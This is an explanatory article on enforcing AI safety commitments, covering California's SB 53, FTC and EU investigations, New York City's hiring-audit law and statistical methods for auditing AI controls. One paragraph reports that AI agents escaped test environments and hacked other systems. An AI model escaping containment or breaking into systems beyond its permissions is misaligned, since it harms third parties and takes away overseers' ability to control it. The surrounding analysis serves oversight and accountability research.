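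OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed its approach. It listed six updates to the Astra system card between 9 and 29 September, and none added tiers. The capability assessments in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still follow the categories of the Preparedness Framework. No authority has publicly decided who is right.

### What officials have investigated instead

Officials have moved faster on incidents than on missing paperwork. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena about incidents involving its operations and models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department says it is also monitoring whether AI companies more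 broadly comply with California law. The subpoena isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong, and the investigation isn't about the missing tiers.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating too. According to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), the commission reportedly asked both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which applies whether or not a company has a safety framework. The commission could therefore also act against the bank if the bank advertised AI reviews it never carried out.

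Regulators in the European Union have had stronger powers since August. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the act.

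Officials have good reason to start with incidents. A hack has a victim, a date and a trail of records, whereas a missing tier may have harmed nobody. An investigation could also show indirectly whether the company kept its promises, because investigators may ask for risk assessments and monitoring records from the weeks before the hack. But if officials check a company's records only after something has gone wrong, a company that breaks its framework without causing an accident has little to fear, which is a serious limitation for a law about disasters that have never happened.

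### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 gives a longer record of how deployers respond to a legal duty. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers also have to post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations.

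Unlike SB 53, the law specifies what to measure. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Ratios below 0.8 often count as a warning sign in American discrimination cases. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other laws.

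In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for an audit report and a notice, much as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that doesn't use such a tool has nothing to post, and one that does may still fall outside the law, which covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A retailer whose recruiters see a score and nearly always agree with it can say that the recruiters make the decisions and that it therefore doesn't have to post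 anything.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tools, and it doesn't have to publish that decision. Compliance with the audit rule could have been 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used covered tools, or about 5% if all of them did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it.

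Employers' discretion may also have affected which audits were published. Nearly all of the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got an embarrassing result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that it didn't need to post an audit.

A government inspector could settle such questions by asking employers how they use their software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints from the public, but it had received only two in about two years. That isn't surprising, since an applicant who never gets a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected them. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline,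 operators misdirected three quarters of them.

The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those may be lawful, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give. But even if half were, the department would still have missed most of the violations.

So the city had an enforcement policy but mostly didn't carry it out. Company managers could have worked out that a fine was unlikely, as the corporate service providers who ignored the rule on shell companies seem to have done. With the law in place, somebody needs to check whether the city keeps its promises, as well as whether companies keep theirs.

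The two laws give companies discretion over different things. New York City prescribes the test but lets employers decide whether it applies to them. California lets companies write the test themselves, though its definition of a large frontier developer leaves them little room to dispute whether they are covered.

### The incentive to write vague promises

A law that makes companies keep their own promises may encourage them to promise less. Suppose one frontier developer writes, "We will not release a model that scores above 50% on this test until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards." Another writes, "We consider outside input where appropriate." If both release a dangerous model without consulting anyone, the attorney general has a good case against the first company and almost none against the second.

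Vague wording also helps a company defend its statements about itself, because it lets more of them count as reasonable under the good-faith exemption. The exemption doesn't cover the failure to comply, but the attorney general would still have to prove what the rule required. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low minimum standard, because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed.

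The fines alone are too small to explain much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will someday want to break a precise promise, and a 50% chance that the attorney general would then sue and win. Its expected fine for one violation is at most

0.20 × 0.50 × $1 million = $100,000

That is a trivial sum for a company with revenue of over $500 million, so the fine gives it little reason either to honor a precise promise or to remove it from its policy. Restoring the original maximum of $10 million, ten times the current one, would strengthen both incentives. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably matter more than the fine at present, and they also encourage companies both to honor precise promises and to remove them.

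OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. In February it was defending the wording of its Preparedness Framework against a claim that the law made it binding. Three months later it published a separate document to meet its legal duties, and said the Preparedness Framework may describe practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can now put a stricter promise in the older document, where the attorney general may find it harder to enforce. It may have had other reasons, since the new document is also a public summary of the framework OpenAI uses under the EU's code of practice.

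The same document is also evidence that the law expanded what OpenAI promises. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't treat as separate categories, and it applies to smaller disasters. The Midas Project could make its complaint about loss of control only because OpenAI had included that category in its legal framework. Without SB 53, OpenAI might never have published the tiers it is accused of ignoring.

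Companies were weakening their promises before the law existed. xAI published its weakened framework a month before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training soon after the law took effect, but gave reasons other than the law. With so few companies to study and the law in force for less than a year, nobody can yet say whether it has made frameworks vaguer. A researcher could compare the specific commitments in each framework before and after January 2026, and check whether companies below the law's revenue threshold changed theirs in the same way.

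### Who should write the standard

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by setting some of the rules themselves. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for doing this, which California published in November 2026 and which are not law. Under these proposals, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order them to shut down a model in an emergency.

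Newsom has also told state agencies to speed up work on two laws already signed. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The experiment in Gujarat suggests such standards should cover who chooses and pays the auditor.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give the best reason for letting companies write their own rules at first. AI changes quickly and the companies have much of the expertise, so a government that acts too early may lock in a rule that doesn't work. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to gather evidence for better laws. Several people involved in their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic and the Californian office that receives incident reports. But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that SB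 53 is sufficient, and they think the state still has to decide how detailed a framework should be.

That choice offers a middle course. The state could let a company choose its own threshold but require it to name the test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and what it will publish afterwards. OpenAI could then have kept its tiers for loss of control, but would have had to say beforehand whether readers would see them. New York City could similarly require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, why not. An inspector could then check a specific claim against the employer's records.

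## What kind of evidence would show that a control is working?

An inspector who can demand records still has to decide which ones to look at and how many. Pollsters and researchers can't demand records, so they need other ways to check a company's answer when it simply says "yes". The bank's claim that it reviews every high-risk AI system before release is a good test case, because a single missed review makes it false. Reviewers finished 33 of last year's 40 reviews on time and five late, and they missed the other two. A poll of executives would probably not reveal any of these seven lapses. The methods most likely to find them cost more and need the bank's cooperation.

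### Asking about named practices

The easiest way to improve an ordinary poll is to ask about specific practices instead of agreement with general statements. A bank executive can sincerely agree that the bank uses AI responsibly without having anything particular in mind. The same executive would find it harder to say that a named reviewer signs off on each system before launch if no such person exists.

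Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) shows how much the answers can change. Fifth Quadrant, a research company, surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI at Australian organisations with at least 20 employees. The Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored the work. Respondents answered questions about the same subjects in several forms, including whether people can challenge what an AI system decides:

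- 80% agreed that their organisation had a timely process for challenging its AI systems or their results.
- 57% gave their organisation at least 8 out of 10 for explaining AI decisions and letting people contest them.
- 36% said their organisation had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions.

The same people gave these answers in the same survey, so a difference in the sample can't explain the drop. At least 44% of respondents agreed that they had a process but did not report a formal one. Some of them may have had an informal process that works well.

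The size of the gap depends on which questions one compares. Fifth Quadrant found its largest gap, 35 percentage points, in human oversight. It compared the 58% who were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control or intervention with the 23% who had specific oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems. But 37% said they had mechanisms that let people intervene in AI decisions, which is a closer match to the confidence question and gives a gap of 21 points.

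The overall index score is less informative than the individual answers, because organisations earn points for plans. Each of 45 practices is worth two points if the organisation has implemented it and one if it only plans to. An organisation that had implemented nothing but planned everything would score 50 out of 100, enough to be categorised as "Implementing". The average score was 43, but the averages for each category imply that organisations had implemented only 14 or 15 of the 45 practices on average, or about a third. However, 67 of the 418 organisations were still introducing AI, so some of them may have had nothing to control yet.

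Fifth Quadrant also put the index online as a self-assessment tool, and nearly 250 organisations used it. Their average score of 44 matched the original survey's, which Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats as a sign that the score fairly reflects the national picture. But there were large differences between the two samples. For example, 53% of the organisations that used the tool had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the original survey. Organisations in both samples reported more committees than controls on autonomous systems, but nobody checked their answers.

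The bank could answer a question about named practices in a few minutes. The question would help an executive who had never thought about who does the reviews, but not one who had read the policy and assumed that staff follow it.

### Asking managers and staff separately

A pollster could ask the bank's executives and the people who release its systems the same question. Zapier's poll of leaders and practitioners came close, but the two groups chose from different lists of answers. It would be better to ask the staff about an event they took part in, such as "When did a reviewer sign off the last high-risk system your team released, and when did it go live?"

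If the chief risk officer reports that all 40 systems were reviewed, but three of ten project leaders can't name a reviewer, at least one side is probably wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, since a reviewer may have approved a system without the project leader knowing. Agreement between them wouldn't prove that the reviews happened either, because managers and staff may both be repeating what they learned in the same training course.

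This method requires more interviews and usually the company's permission. If the bank chooses which staff take part, it can leave out the teams that skip reviews. Staff may also fear for their jobs, so the pollster has to keep individual answers from managers. Even then, the pollster could miss a system that the personnel department bought without telling IT.

### Interviews scored without knowledge of the results

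The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen faced a similar problem in measuring how well companies are managed. In what became the World Management Survey, interviewers phoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers and asked open questions about how they ran the plant. The interviewers then scored 18 practices from one to five, using written criteria for each score.

The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring them, so they had less reason to guess the "right" answer. The interviewers didn't know how well the companies were doing financially. Otherwise, they might have given a very profitable company a high score for an ordinary answer. Bloom and Van Reenen then compared the scores with the companies' accounts and found that companies with higher management scores tended to be more productive and profitable.

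An interviewer at the bank could ask what happened to the last system sent for review, and for an example of a review that changed something. A manager who can describe only the policy would score 1, while a manager who can say which release a reviewer recently stopped, and what the team did next, would score 5.

These interviews need trained staff and much of each manager's time. They produce a judgment about the review process rather than a count of missed reviews, so an articulate manager could score well without mentioning the two systems that nobody reviewed. If a frontier developer's agents had been in the news, it would also be hard to find interviewers who knew nothing about its record. And most AI governance scores can't be checked against an outcome like productivity, although the bank's lending errors might serve that purpose for its credit model.

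### List experiments

Some respondents know about a missed review but won't admit it. A list experiment lets them report it without anyone knowing that they did. The pollster randomly divides the respondents into two groups and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "My company uses a chatbot for customer service". The other group sees the same four and a fifth statement: "In the past year, my company released a high-risk AI system without the review its policy required."

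Respondents say only how many of the statements are true, not which ones. Since chance decided who saw the longer list, the difference between the two averages estimates how many companies missed a review:

share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.1 and 1.8, the estimate is 30%.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because answers to the harmless statements vary too. Suppose each group has 500 people and the counts in each group have a standard deviation of one. The margin of error is then about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about three if the pollster had asked all 1,000 people directly. Reducing it to three points would take about 17,000 respondents, and a pollster would struggle to find that many executives who know about their company's AI.

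Careless respondents also distort the result. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one. If one respondent in ten did this, the poll's estimate would be that 5% of companies had missed a review even if none had. This problem is especially likely in polls that use paid panels.

A list experiment gives respondents less reason to lie, but it can't correct honest mistakes. It also estimates a rate for a whole group, so it can't show whether this bank missed a review unless the pollster surveys many of its staff.

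### Requests for dated records

A researcher can also ask for the review itself, with the dates of the signature and the launch. Comparing the two dates is the simplest way to find the five late reviews. A project leader may remember that a review took place but forget that it happened the week after launch.

The researcher should choose the releases, because a company that chooses its own examples will send good ones. Someone could backdate a signed form, so automatic records from the release software are better evidence. The main obstacles are staff time and confidentiality, and many companies would refuse. Those that agreed would probably keep better records than the rest.

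The AI Company Data Initiative, which began in 2024 and produced the collection of disclosures from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, goes part of the way towards providing such evidence by asking companies to add to what their public documents show. Companies that take part receive scorecards comparing them with others, and a group of ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management supports the project. The scorecards and investor support give companies a reason to answer, but also to present themselves favourably.

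In the initiative's first results, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found 836 companies that reported some kind of AI impact assessment, but only 28.7% of these also reported a policy on human oversight. The two should go together because an assessment identifies what could go wrong and an oversight policy establishes who can step in. Only 15.4% of all the companies said they could trace the ethical effects of their AI systems to a responsible person or organisation. The initiative could learn more by asking companies when they last carried out each practice they report.

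### An auditor's random sample

An auditor with access to the bank could choose releases at random from a complete list and look for a review dated before each one. Random selection prevents the bank from steering the auditor towards good examples and lets the auditor calculate how many missed reviews there could be among the releases not checked.

If a share *p* of releases had no timely review, the chance that a random sample of *n* releases would contain no lapses is

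(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a sample of 59 and a true rate of 5%, this is

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%

If an auditor randomly selects 59 of the reviews a bank was required to do and finds that all were done on time, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the bank missed fewer than about 5% of its reviews. This is because a bank that missed 5% would pass the test less than one time in 20. Stricter claims require much larger samples.

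| Releases sampled, with no lapses found | Highest plausible share of missed reviews |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

These numbers barely depend on how many releases the company has, as long as it has many more than the auditor samples. A company with 2,000 releases could still have missed almost 100 reviews even if all 59 sampled files were good. A single lapse among the 59 would disprove the claim that the company reviews every release, and would raise the highest plausible rate of missed reviews to about 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one lapse and still claim a rate below 5% has to plan a sample of 93 from the start.

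Our bank has only 40 releases, so the auditor should check them all. A random sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the seven lapses. But even if all ten files were in order, as many as nine of the 40 reviews could plausibly have been late or missing. A frontier developer also releases few enough models for an auditor to check every one, but it has far more training runs and internal uses of AI, which embedded assessors could sample.

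The calculation works only if the list is complete. Suppose a larger bank has a register of 1,000 releases, all properly reviewed, but its staff have released another 250 systems without recording or reviewing them. Every release sampled from the register would have been reviewed, yet the bank would have missed 20% of its reviews. In EY's September poll, about a quarter of large American companies said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents, so they could not give an auditor a complete list. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that only about 80 of the 2,972 companies (2.7%) publicly reported a formal register of their AI models, though others may keep one privately.

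An auditor can check the register against a source that the AI team doesn't control, such as payment records. If 80 of the 100 AI tools in those records are also in the register, the register covers about 80% of the tools the bank pays for. It probably covers a smaller share of the free ones, which leave no invoice. The auditor should also sample systems that the bank has labelled low-risk, in case a team chose that label to avoid a review.

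Even a complete set of review files shows only that the reviews took place. To find out whether reviewers catch problems, the auditor could plant known faults in test systems and send them through the normal process without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers catch all 59 planted faults, they probably miss fewer than 5% of similar faults, though they might still miss kinds of fault that the auditor didn't think to plant.

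### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can already hire outside auditors to examine how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures for managing the AI it develops or uses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body. The auditors first examine the system's documents and design, then assess whether it operates effectively. According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a guide for companies seeking certification, auditors test committees, risk assessments and the handling of complaints, and use representative sampling to test some controls.

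A certificate is better evidence than an executive's answer because someone from outside has examined the work as well as the policy. But it covers the management system, not each release, and doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The bank could have a sound system for finding and correcting missed reviews and still have missed seven last year.

The certificate may also cover less of the company than a reader assumes. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. If the bank certified only its IT department, the certificate would provide no evidence about AI tools that the lending department bought for itself. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also says that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

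Certifiers had no international standard for AI audits until July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies, and IEC (2025) says it is meant to help them demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. Shortly before publication, Quinn (2025) reported that BSI hoped the standard would prevent a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. Earlier certificates may be just as sound, but readers have less assurance about the certifiers who issued them. Companies also normally choose and pay their certifier, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

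A company can say it follows the standard without holding a certificate. In the Australian index, 36% of respondents said their organisation had the standard "in place", but the survey didn't ask for a certificate. In the AI Company Data Initiative, 13% of companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework, and 10% of those named ISO or IEC standards on AI, or about 1.3% of the whole sample. The two projects covered different kinds of companies, and some may follow the standard without saying so publicly. But a company that has paid for a certificate usually wants customers to know, so most of the 36% in the Australian index probably don't have one.

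A customer who sees a certificate should ask which departments it covers and how many releases the auditors sampled. If the auditors checked only 10, they could easily have missed a problem that affects one release in 20.
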